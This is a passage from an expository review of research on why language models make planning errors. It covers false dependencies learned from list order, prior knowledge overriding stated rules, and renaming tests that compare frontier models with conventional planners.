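Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, tried to induce this kind of error. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on invented scenarios that gave only the order of events, which had names like "event1". In one version of the data, the sentences always named the earlier event first, as in "X preceded Y". They then tested the model on pairs in which X was a cause of Y, asking it to choose between "X causes Y", "Y causes X" and no causal link.

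The model chose correctly 93% of the time when the correct option named X first ("X causes Y"), but 2% of the time when it named Y first ("Y is caused by X"). When the training sentences had always named the later event first, the figures were 0% and 100%. The model had learned the order in which the sentences named the events, regardless of which event happened first.

Varying the order of mention in 10% of the data reduced this reliance on word order. The model then made a subtler error, inferring that X had caused Y because X happened first. A planning model could confuse list order, time order and dependency in the same way. But the events in this experiment had no content, so the model had few other cues to use, and Llama 2 is now very old.

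Wu and colleagues explain mathematically how false associations can arise. They treat planning as finding a path through a graph of tasks. Each training example consists of a start, a target and the path between them, in that order, and the model learns by predicting each next task. The penalty for a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the task that came next.

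Suppose that 100 training plans end with testing and include the backup. In 90 of them the next step is setting up the server, and in the other 10 it is telling the staff. The total penalty then depends on the probability that the model gives to the server:

| Probability given to "set up the server" | Total penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 69.3 |
| 0.90 | 32.5 |
| 0.99 | 47.0 |

The penalty is lowest when the prediction matches the frequency in the data. Wu and colleagues prove this in general:

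- Best prediction for a next task = times it came next ÷ all cases with the same target and current task

The formula reflects only how often writers put the steps in a given order, not why. If 90 of 100 writers put the server after the backup out of habit, the model learns the same probability, 0.90, as it would if that order were necessary.

The formula also allows for gaps in what the model learns. Suppose the training data contain the paths a→b→c and b→c→d, but no path that goes through a to d. A person can join the two into a→b→c→d. The model has no counts for steps from a when the target is d, so training does not constrain its prediction there. This resembles the missed chains in the recipes.

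The proof has a narrow scope. It assumes that each prediction depends only on the target and the current task, but a language model can use its whole prompt. It covers writing a path after training on paths from one fixed graph, not judging whether one step in a list needs another. It also describes the best possible fit to the training data and does not estimate the size of the effect in any real model.

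It also doesn't cover the reinforcement learning that developers use to train reasoning models, in which a model tries out answers and is rewarded for correct ones. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to this case. It shows that with a simple right-or-wrong reward, each round amounts to ordinary training on the model's own correct paths. The gain comes from exploration, which finds some correct paths that were not in the original data. On a graph of Blocksworld moves, the model learned some of the rarer moves poorly from ordinary training and better from reinforcement learning.

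Under the standard method, however, the model's answers kept getting less varied even after it got every training problem right. A planner with this flaw might always write independent steps in the same order. The experiments used a single-layer network, so it's unclear from them how far any of this applies to a commercial model.

### "Happens before" without a plan

Models can also report too many relations when there is no list of steps to misread. In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) wanted to check rules for systems such as care robots, so they asked GPT-4 how the events in those rules were related. One possible relation was "happens before", as when closing a door happens before locking it.

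In early trials the model wrongly found more relations than the researchers expected, so they added an example of each relation to the prompt. They also used a program to remove logical contradictions. Four of their colleagues (an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist) then reviewed the 103 remaining relations and accepted only 53. Just one of those was a "happens before" relation. The researchers don't report how many "happens before" relations the model proposed, so the error rate for that type can't be calculated. The events came from a set of definitions, so list order is unlikely to have caused the errors. Some extra dependencies may instead come from a general tendency to find relations.

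### A test for any plan

Anyone with access to the model can test whether its dependencies follow the order of the list. For the server move, the tester shows the model the list with the backup first and asks three questions:

- Must the backup finish before the server set-up starts?
- Must the server set-up wait until after the backup?
- Must the server set-up finish before the backup starts?

The first two questions test the same claim in different words, so their answers should match. The third tests the opposite claim, which exposes a model that answers yes to every question. The tester then puts the server set-up first and asks the same questions in a new conversation. The questions should describe the steps rather than number them, since the numbers would refer to different steps after the swap.

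| Backup listed first | Server listed first | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Server needs backup | Backup needs server | The dependency follows the list. |
| Server needs backup | Server needs backup | List order is not the cause. The dependency may be real, or a false belief from training. |
| Neither needs the other | Neither needs the other | The model treats the steps as independent. |
| Each needs the other | Each needs the other | The model agrees with whatever the question claims. |

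Changing the order takes some care, because one of the two steps may be linked by a dependency to a step between them. The backup and the software installation are independent, but swapping them would put the installation before the server exists. The tester can avoid this by moving the backup to just after the installation. If the two steps under test are dependent, any list that reverses them will be wrong, but a sound model should still give the same answer.

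Models can also change their answers by chance, so the tester should repeat some questions without changing the list. Suppose a plan has 20 arrows, and the model's answers change for 2 of them when the questions are repeated unchanged and for 9 after a swap. List order then probably caused about seven of the nine changes, and those nine arrows are the first to check against the task. A plan with 30 steps has 435 pairs of steps, but a tester looking for extra dependencies only needs to check the pairs that the plan connects.

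## When prior knowledge replaces the stated rules

A false dependency that remains when the list is reordered may come from training, for instance from texts in which backups come first. Prior knowledge can replace a task's stated rules in three situations.

| Situation | Example | Error in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt is silent, and the model supplies a default. | A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away. People usually walk that far, so the model recommends walking. | Missing dependency: the car has to get there first. |
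| The prompt contradicts the default, and the model keeps the default. | A simulated robot can heat food in one action without putting it down. The plan follows a real kitchen and puts the food in an oven first. | Invented steps, and extra dependencies on them |
| The prompt resembles a famous problem, and the model imports that problem's constraints. | The prompt states that a puzzle is not the Tower of Hanoi. The model applies the Tower of Hanoi's rules anyway. | Extra preconditions |

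### When the prompt is silent

The car-wash question began as a post on the social network Mastodon. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the post's writer asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive, and all four answered "walk".

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured the error more closely by putting the question to seven models in six wordings and comparing the probabilities each model gave to "walk" and "drive". Six models preferred "walk" in every wording, and even the least confident of them gave it roughly nine times the probability of "drive". Across this question and two similar ones, those six models got only 9 of 108 prompts right, while the seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18.

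The researchers then varied the distance and compared the answers with those for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is fine. The car has to be at the car wash to be washed, so the answer should be "drive" at every distance. But the models' preference for walking changed with distance in much the same way for both trips, and was lower for the car wash by a roughly constant amount. The models therefore took the car into account, but only as one consideration against walking, when it should have ruled walking out.

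*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the error to the number in the prompt, which leads the model to treat the question as one about distance. The experiments fit this explanation, since hiding or contradicting the distance moved every model towards "drive", while changing the goal had small and inconsistent effects. But a short distance can only suggest walking to a model that has learned that people walk short distances, so the number and that learned default probably cause the error together. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers, models averaged 40% on the category for unstated physical requirements like this one. *BrainBench* argues that the models know a car wash needs a car but fail to use that knowledge.

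A model's default assumption can add a dependency as easily as it can hide one. For example, a model that assumes the booking software has to create its own database will plan to restore the database only after installing the software, and nothing in the prompt will correct the assumption.

### When the prompt contradicts the default

Relying on a default is harder to justify when the prompt states a different rule. *RPMS* (2026), a planning system for household agents, gives the model a list of rules that depart from common sense. The paper describes one of them, the heating rule in the table above, as a frequent source of errors.

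*Beyond Instruction Following* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on rules with deliberately false conclusions. Each question originally had a correct rule, such as one for working out how two relatives are related. The researchers replaced the rule's conclusion, and the expected answer, with a random wrong one. Under the changed rule, a father's sister might be a nephew, and a model that followed it would answer "nephew". The table shows accuracy when the prompt contained only the rule that the question needed.

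| Task | GPT-4o, true rule | GPT-4o, false rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo, true rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo, false rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family relationships | 81.2% | 37.5% | 95.5% | 98.5% |
| Types of harmful text | 99.7% | 8.2% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Criminal charges | 98.2% | 97.1% | 99.4% | 97.1% |
| Everyday reasoning | 88.7% | 86.9% | 97.1% | 81.7% |

Accuracy fell in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and task, but by widely varying amounts. When the researchers added two irrelevant rules to the prompts about harmful text, GPT-4o's accuracy with false rules rose from 8.2% to 68.4%, although extra rules ought to have made the task harder. This result is hard to explain as a simple conflict between the stated rule and the model's prior knowledge.

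Sun and colleagues also examined the errors models made when they had several rules to choose from. In the family and criminal tasks, the models tended to choose the wrong rule. In the other two tasks, they tended to choose the right rule but draw the wrong conclusion from it. Only the wrong conclusions point clearly to prior knowledge, because the family rules can chain together as many as ten relationships and a model could easily choose the wrong one by losing track.

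Planning often requires a model to combine a stated fact with one from memory. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested this with yes/no questions about causes, on which guessing would score 50%. These are the results for GPT-4o and for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode:

| The prompt's fact | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with prior knowledge | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100% |
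| Is new | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts prior knowledge | Heavy rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cacti grow? | about 50% |

The models scored about 50% because their answers switched between the stored fact and the stated one. A model that always kept its defaults would get questions like the one about cacti wrong every time. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised its accuracy on new facts to about 90% but barely helped with facts that contradicted what it had already learned.

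The same difficulty appears when a model has to act on strange rules, not just answer questions about them. *Code over Words* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which the rules are blocks of text on the board. Moving the blocks changes the rules, so a wall can become something the player walks through, or even the character the player controls. The paper compares levels where the rules match the ordinary meanings of words with levels where they don't and levels where the rules change during play.

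| Player | Ordinary rules | Conflicting rules | Changing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, choosing moves | 62% | 13% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, choosing moves | 58% | 13% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, writing a program to play | 71% | 31% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, writing a program to play | 69% | 31% | 30% |
| People | 96% | 82% | 78% |

People also did worse on the conflicting levels, so the drop can't be entirely specific to language models. But people lost 13 points, while Gemini lost 49 and Claude lost 44 when the models chose moves directly.

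A training experiment gives better evidence that the words themselves interfered. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model to write out a level's rules as a program, which an ordinary search program used to find moves. They trained a second version on pairs of identical maps with contradictory rules, so that it could not get both right by relying on what a wall usually does. This raised success from 89% to 93% on ordinary levels and from 60% to 76% on levels whose rules contradicted the words' usual meanings.

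The researchers also measured how strongly a model leaned towards the stated rule:

- Score = probability of the move that follows the stated rule − probability of the move that follows the word's usual meaning

Llama 3 70B scored −0.18 when the rules were in English and +0.29 when they were in code. In English it did worse than Llama 3 8B, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that larger models can hold more firmly to familiar meanings. The game results don't support this as a general rule, because Qwen2.5 72B beat the 7B version on the conflicting levels, by 6.7% to 2.2% when choosing moves and by 53% to 11% when writing programs.

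### Objects that are not in the room

A prompt can also contradict a default by leaving something out of a complete list. *HEAL*, the study in which a model invented the state "ARRANGED" for a chair, gave 12 models an instruction and a list of everything in a room. The models had to turn the two into a formal goal for a robot. The researchers created 2,574 prompts in which the instruction and the room did not match, then counted how often the absent objects appeared in the goal. These are the rates in the harder of the two simulators:

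| Mismatch | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction mentions an irrelevant object that is not in the room. | 3% | 0% | 81% |
| The room lacks something the task needs. | 31% | 51% | 47% |
| The room has nothing to do with the task. | 61% | 62% | 67% |

Copying from the instruction could account for much of this. "Place book on the shelf" mentions a shelf even if the room doesn't have one. Copying is the most likely explanation for Gemma's 81%, but it doesn't fit the results from the two larger models, which left out nearly all the irrelevant objects and kept many of the ones the task needed. Either training to comply with requests or prior knowledge of what such tasks involve could produce that pattern.

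In one example, both the washing machine and the soap were missing, and the model added only the washing machine. The researchers attributed this to how often the words for a task and its usual equipment occur together. Prior knowledge is a more likely explanation when the instruction doesn't name the object. If a user asks a robot to write an email and the goal includes a keyboard that isn't in the room, the model can't have copied it from the instruction.

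A goal can be wrong even when every object in it exists. When asked to turn on a washing machine in a room that had none, one model turned on the shower. A check that only compares object names with the room's contents would pass that goal. The correct response was to report that the task was impossible, which Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes did.

### When the prompt resembles a famous problem

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model that treated the words "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway. In another puzzle from the paper, a pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A model changed this to "temporarily infertile"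 and calculated the growth, as in the well-known Fibonacci problem.

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made 97 famous puzzles trivial by changing a few words or numbers. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the question is whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. Proving that they can't takes some mathematics. The easy version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon.

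Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 94% of the original puzzles but only 63% of the easy ones. OpenAI's o3 solved 88% and 74%, and GPT-4o solved 75% and 20%. In 38 of the 97 easy puzzles, o1's solution contained assumptions or steps from the original. In 22 of those, the answer was wrong and the solution matched the original's almost exactly. On the chameleon puzzle, o1 reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. It followed the original proof and never mentioned that purple and yellow could pair off.

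More recent models do the same with riddles, at least when they answer without extended reasoning. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the riddle needs no trick.

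The models averaged 84.9% on real riddles and 50.7% on altered ones. A hundred people did better on the altered riddles, averaging 80.5% compared with 50.5% on the real ones. People usually gave the plain answer to the altered riddles even though they read the same question, "How is this possible?", which arguably invites the reader to look for a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted best, while every other model looked for a trick in more than a third of its answers to the altered riddles.

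Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found the same pattern in logic puzzles. They tested eleven models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but did worse than people on the altered versions.

### Prior knowledge or misreading?

A model can produce the same wrong plan by misreading the prompt or by replacing its rules with prior knowledge, but the two causes should produce different patterns of error. Errors from misreading should occur whatever the words mean and become more common as problems get longer. Errors from prior knowledge should tend towards the usual answer and become rarer when the familiar cue is removed.

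Logic problems allow a fairly direct comparison because researchers can keep the form of an argument and change only whether its conclusion is true in the real world. In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on six sets of problems and told them to reason only from the premises. Accuracy averaged 72% when the logic agreed with real-world knowledge and 58% when it conflicted. In the researchers' own set, longer chains of reasoning did not widen the gap, which counts against the idea that the models simply lost track. Asking a model first whether the conclusion was true in reality halved the gap to 7 points.

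Malek and colleagues changed the setting of 64 of their easy puzzles to remove the familiar cue. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch teams. All nine models tested did better on the new versions, by between 5 and 19 points. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, and o3 from 75% to 80%. The famous wording therefore caused some of the errors, but probably not most of them, since rewording removed less than a third of GPT-4o's errors. Some of the remaining errors may be ordinary mistakes, and others may occur because a puzzle about football fans can still resemble one about chameleons.

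Fascendini and colleagues tested how well each model remembered a riddle by giving it the first 40% and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is a correlation, but there would be no reason to expect it if models failed only because they misread the altered riddles.

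Jang and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by scoring only the answers in which the model had understood the altered conditions:

- Score = correct answers that reflect the conditions ÷ all answers that reflect the conditions

Another language model judged whether an answer reflected the conditions by reading the first 15 paragraphs of its reasoning, so the separation is approximate. The results for altered puzzles compare the same models with extended reasoning off and on:

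| Model | Understood the conditions: off | Understood the conditions: on | Score: off | Score: on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84% | 96% | 74% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86% | 97% | 74% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89% | 80% | 80% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 94% | 70% | 69% |

With reasoning on, the Qwen models took in the conditions more often but still gave more wrong answers, which misreading can't easily explain. Reasoning made almost no difference to Gemini. Limiting reasoning isn't a good general remedy. Limiting Qwen3-32B to 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning raised its score on altered competition problems from 33% to 54%, but lowered its score on the originals from 75% to 31%.

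Invented connections in graph colouring have a different explanation. In the main version of this task, a model must assign one of four colours to each of eight points so that no two connected points match. The prompt lists every connection. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* found that most wrong answers were claims that a solvable puzzle was impossible. In 33 of 39 such answers from DeepSeek-R1, the model had invented a connection that would have made the puzzle impossible. The same was true of 15 of 16 answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro on a version about friends choosing shirts, but only 17 of 143 from Grok 3 Mini at its low reasoning setting.

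To test whether invented connections caused the wrong answers, the researchers built solvable puzzles that would become impossible if the model added the connection it most often invented. Error rates rose in almost every case. This is good evidence that false connections lead to false conclusions, but not that the connections come from prior knowledge, because the graphs were random and nothing in training could indicate which points were connected. The models most often connected the last two points on the list, numbers 6 and 7, or George and Heather in the version about friends, which fits a failure to keep similar items apart. The researchers suggest that the models may also confuse the prompt with their own earlier reasoning.

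A model can also add false dependencies when it checks someone else's work. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 reviewed finished graph colourings and typically objected that two points of the same colour were connected when they weren't. An extra dependency alone is therefore not evidence that a model relied on prior knowledge. It becomes evidence if it matches what is usual and disappears when the wording becomes unfamiliar. Renaming experiments test for this.

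### When the default is useful

The right answer to the car-wash question also comes from prior knowledge, since the prompt never states that the car has to be there. Such knowledge can also help a conventional planning program. *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025) describes a problem on which standard search methods examined 275,000 states and took 50 to 55 seconds to find a seven-step plan. The same methods became fast with a few added preconditions proposed by a language model. This is a single example, and the preconditions have to be correct, because a false one could rule out the only plan that works.

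Telling a model to ignore everything it knows would therefore remove useful requirements along with false ones. It is safer to ask the model to list its added requirements separately from those in the prompt. A person can then strike out "restore only after installation" and keep "bring the car".

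## Testing whether a model plans from names or from rules

Malek and colleagues replaced the chameleons in their story with football fans, which removed one familiar cue but still left a story told in ordinary words. The renaming test removes more. A tester gives the model the same planning problem twice, once with its usual names and once with new ones, and leaves the rules unchanged. A model that plans from the rules should do equally well both times. If a model does worse with the new names, some of its success with the usual ones depended on the words.

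The idea comes from Mystery, a planning domain created by Drew McDermott. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) applied it to Blocksworld, using misleading words in one version and random strings in the other. The table shows one plan under three sets of names that Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues used in their experiments (*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, 2026). Block A starts on block B, and the goal is to have B on C.

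| Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| unstack A from B | feast A from B | xavirm A B |
| put down A | succumb A | jchntg A |
| pick up B | attack B | tltezi B |
| stack B on C | overcome B from C | deesdu B C |

The facts get new names too. In the misleading version, picking up a block is called "attack". It still has three preconditions, but now the object must have "province" and "planet", and there must be "harmony". The prompt states all of this, so a patient reader could solve the problem without guessing that it is about blocks.

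### How to run the test

1. List every name in the problem: the actions, the objects, and the predicates (the words for facts, such as "clear").
2. Give each one a new name and use it everywhere, including in the starting state, the goal and any worked example. No two things may share a name.
3. Translate a known solution into the new names and run it through a validator. If it fails, the renaming has changed the problem.
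4. Give the model both versions with the same instructions, settings and limit on reasoning.
5. Validate both sets of plans. A plan fails if it uses a name that is not in the rules the model saw.
6. Compare the results problem by problem, and repeat some runs to see how much they vary by chance.

A drop in a model's score on this test must come from the wording, because nothing else differs. Each problem has the same possible moves, solutions and shortest plan as before. A conventional planning program, which treats names as arbitrary labels, solves the same problems in both versions.

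Renaming can affect a model's plans in several ways. New names remove helpful hints, and misleading words also add wrong ones. Random strings are hard to reproduce exactly. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), for example, the action for stacking a block is called `j4gv801gnu2it0yj`, and a model that gets one character wrong has written an action that doesn't exist. Testing with both misleading words and random strings helps to tell these causes apart.

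The problems in the two versions also have to be the same ones. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, tested Qwen 2.5-72B on 40 Blocksworld problems and on 40 disguised problems that they had generated separately. It solved 30% of the ordinary ones and 35% of the disguised ones, which would suggest that names don't matter. They then took one set of 40 problems and replaced more and more of the action and predicate names with meaningless ones:

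| Names replaced | Problems solved, of 40 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 67.5% |
| A quarter | 25 | 62.5% |
| Half | 19 | 47.5% |
| Three quarters | 15 | 37.5% |
| All | 16 | 40.0% |

The model never refused to answer. Its extra failures were plans with badly written actions or actions that were impossible at that point.

With only 40 problems, the small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. Even the overall drop of 11 could come from losing 11 problems and gaining none, which would be strong evidence, or from losing 15 and gaining 4, which would be weaker. The 95% intervals for the first and last rows overlap slightly, at 52% to 80% and 26% to 55%. The published example of a disguised prompt also contains the comment "Blocks planning domain", which reveals what the renaming is supposed to hide. If the test prompts had the same comment, the real effect of the names may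 be larger than the table shows.

### The early verdict

The first results were very poor. In *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests that many later studies use, GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 Blocksworld problems with misleading names (4.3%) and 12 of 600 with random ones (2%). The researchers concluded that the model's success with ordinary names more likely came from pattern matching than from reasoning. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* had reached a similar conclusion, more cautiously, about GPT-3 and other models of that time.

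According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), the reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8% of the same 600 problems with ordinary names, 52.8% with misleading words and 37.3% with random strings. These problems are small, with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps, and the model's success with ordinary names fell quickly on larger ones. So o1-preview could clearly solve some problems without the familiar words, but misleading words reduced its successes by almost half and random strings by more than 60%.

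### Recent models against planning programs

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set a much harder test. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, package delivery, lifts and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The largest Blocksworld problem had 477 blocks. Each model got the formal rules, two worked examples from other domains and one attempt, with no tools. A second version of the problems replaced every action, predicate and object name with random strings. A validator checked every plan.

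| Solver | Solved with normal names, of 360 | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a planning program | 234 | 234 | none |
| LAMA, an older planning program | 204 | 204 | none |

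The drops for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are too large to be chance. GPT-5 did worse in all eight domains, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 19 solved Blocksworld problems to 3. Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop of 14 is less certain. Two independent samples of 360 problems would differ by that much by chance about a quarter of the time. Both totals came from the same problems, so chance is probably a less likely explanation than that. But results from single attempts vary. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more delivery problems with random names than with normal ones, and Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld problems.

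Part of the loss may also come from reaching the token limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning when the names were random, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. A model that can work out a plan from the rules, but needs more tokens to do it, will fail some problems under a fixed limit.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more problems overall than the planning program Scorpion Maidu, but its lead came mostly from two domains, making sandwiches for children (44 to 23) and collecting spanners (45 to 30). Scorpion Maidu solved more problems about lifts (45 to 36) and planetary rovers (31 to 16). Using the best of the study's three planning programs for each domain would have solved 253 problems. The programs had one processor core and half an hour per problem, and usually needed only seconds. The language models used far more computing power. The test also accepted any valid plan,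 and planning programs still have a clear advantage when the plan has to be the shortest possible.

Even so, these results refute the general claim that language models can't plan. GPT-3.5 solved none of these problems, but the best models now write valid plans of more than 200 steps, and one plan from GPT-5 had 1,729. The early studies support only the narrower claim that the models of 2022 and 2023 solved few problems and relied heavily on familiar words for the ones they did solve. Later models still rely on familiar words to varying degrees. In Kharlapenko and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 solved 92% of four-block problems with ordinary names and 18% with misleading ones.

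Results also depend heavily on which model a study tests. *EvoPlan* (2026), which combines a language model with formal planning, still reports that language models planning directly solve 0% of renamed Blocksworld problems. The combined system, running on the small open model Qwen3-32B, solved 99.7% with ordinary names, 74.0% with misleading words and 78.7% with random strings. Formal planning helped greatly, but the names still affected the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the newest model in any of these experiments, and companies have released stronger ones since.

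### When the model sees through the disguise

A model might do well with new names because it still recognises the problem. Corrêa and colleagues could read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that the model regularly identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone. For example, it identified Sokoban from rules that described pushing things around a grid. It could then use what it had learned about Sokoban in training.

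If recognition explained the model's success, it should have lost many more problems in the domains it didn't recognise. It didn't:

| Domains | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised: Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban, Transport | 104 | 97 |
| Not recognised: Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers, Spanner | 141 | 134 |

It lost seven problems in each group. This is good evidence that the model could plan from the stated rules, at least in those four unrecognised domains.

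For QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from 2025, recognizing the problem seems to have mattered more. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that it solved 65% of Blocksworld problems when the names were random strings, but no more than 48% with any set of real words. With the random strings, the model wrote that the problem was Blocksworld and translated the names back. It used about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for the misleading words. The researchers suspect that some version of the disguised problem was in its training data. Its 65% score is therefore weak evidence that it can plan from unfamiliar rules. A tester who sees this could change one of the rules as well as the names, so that a remembered solution no longer works.

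### Some names do more damage than others

Most studies try one or two sets of new names. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried 20 on the same 300 problems, which makes it possible to see how much the choice matters. These are some of QwQ-32B's results:

| Names for pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Solved |
|---|---|
| The ordinary names | 96% |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| illuminate, silence, distill, divest | 47% |
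| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27% |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |
| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% |

The model kept half its ability with the "whisper" names but almost none with the gardening names, so testers who rename things should use several sets of names and report the result for each.

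The researchers think names that belong together are the hardest to ignore. The words "plant", "harvest", "nurture" and "prune" imply an order, since nobody harvests before planting, but that order has nothing to do with blocks. This explanation fits the gardening and courtroom names. It fits the cooking names less well, because the model did about as well with "chop, serve, season, taste" as with complete nonsense. Some names in the table also mean roughly the opposite of the action. "Release" stands for picking up, "grasp" for putting down, "separate" for stacking and "combine" for unstacking. A model that followed the everyday meanings would do the reverse of what the rules require.

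Of these experiments, the tests with opposite and orderly names are the most relevant to dependency errors. If a model puts planting before harvesting because of what the words usually mean, when the rules don't require that order, it has added a false dependency.

Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, went looking for the worst names, using a small language model trained to invent names that make planners fail. They tested these on Blocksworld and on two simple tasks in a grid. In one of these an agent has to find an object. In the other it has to pick up a key and unlock a door. The figures are for models that wrote the whole plan in one go:

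| Task and model | Ordinary names | Random English words | Worst-case names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door, DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Unlock a door, o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| Find an object, DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| Find an object, o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| Blocksworld, o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% |

Random words lowered scores only a little when the task was to find an object, but a lot in Blocksworld. The worst-case names lowered scores seriously almost everywhere, even though all three tasks are easy for these models with ordinary names. They also lowered the scores of models that had not been used to choose them. On Blocksworld, gpt-oss-120b scored 93% with ordinary names, 21% with random words and 12% with worst-case names.

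Action names like "toddlerfrostingfibonacci" are extreme and unlikely to appear outside an experiment, so the 14% isn't an estimate of how models do with ordinary unfamiliar terms. A company's internal tool names or machine-generated identifiers are closer to the random words. The study is recent, but the models it tested are from 2025.

Name length doesn't seem to explain the failures. On the object-finding task, names in the worst-case sets that usually made DeepSeek-R1 fail averaged 11 characters, while names in the sets that rarely did averaged 16. The model's use of expressions like "wait", which often come before a correction, is more informative. It used them about 4 times per attempt with the sets that usually made it fail, about 34 times with the sets that rarely did, and about 61 times with ordinary names. In one Blocksworld example, the model worked out that its first action was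 impossible, wrote "Perhaps the objects are not what I think", and submitted the plan anyway.

### What changes inside the model

Kharlapenko and colleagues examined QwQ-32B's internal activity to find out how a reasoning model handles new names. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and revises that vector through dozens of layers. Tokens that the model treats alike tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. The researchers could therefore check whether the vectors for "attack" in one version of the problem came to resemble those for "illuminate" in another, since both words stand for picking up a block.

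They took the average vector for each action word at different points in the model's reasoning, then removed what all the actions in that version had in common:

- Distinctive part of an action = its average vector − the average vector of all the actions

Early in the reasoning, the distinctive parts of the vectors for "attack" and "illuminate" had little in common. They grew more similar as the model worked, while the vectors for words naming different actions moved further apart. The similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, usually when the model stopped examining actions one at a time and began to chain them together. By then, the vectors reflected more of what each action did in the puzzle and less of what the word normally means.

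This change also happened with the ordinary names, so it isn't just a way of coping with strange ones. It isn't specific to reasoning models either. The model QwQ was built from had no reasoning training, but its vectors changed in much the same way when it was given QwQ's reasoning. Reasoning training may help mainly by getting the model to write enough text for the change to take place.

But a change that accompanies success doesn't necessarily cause it. To test this, the researchers took the later, refined vectors from problems the model had solved and mixed them in near the start of its reasoning on new problems:

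- New vector = ⅔ × original vector + ⅓ × refined vector

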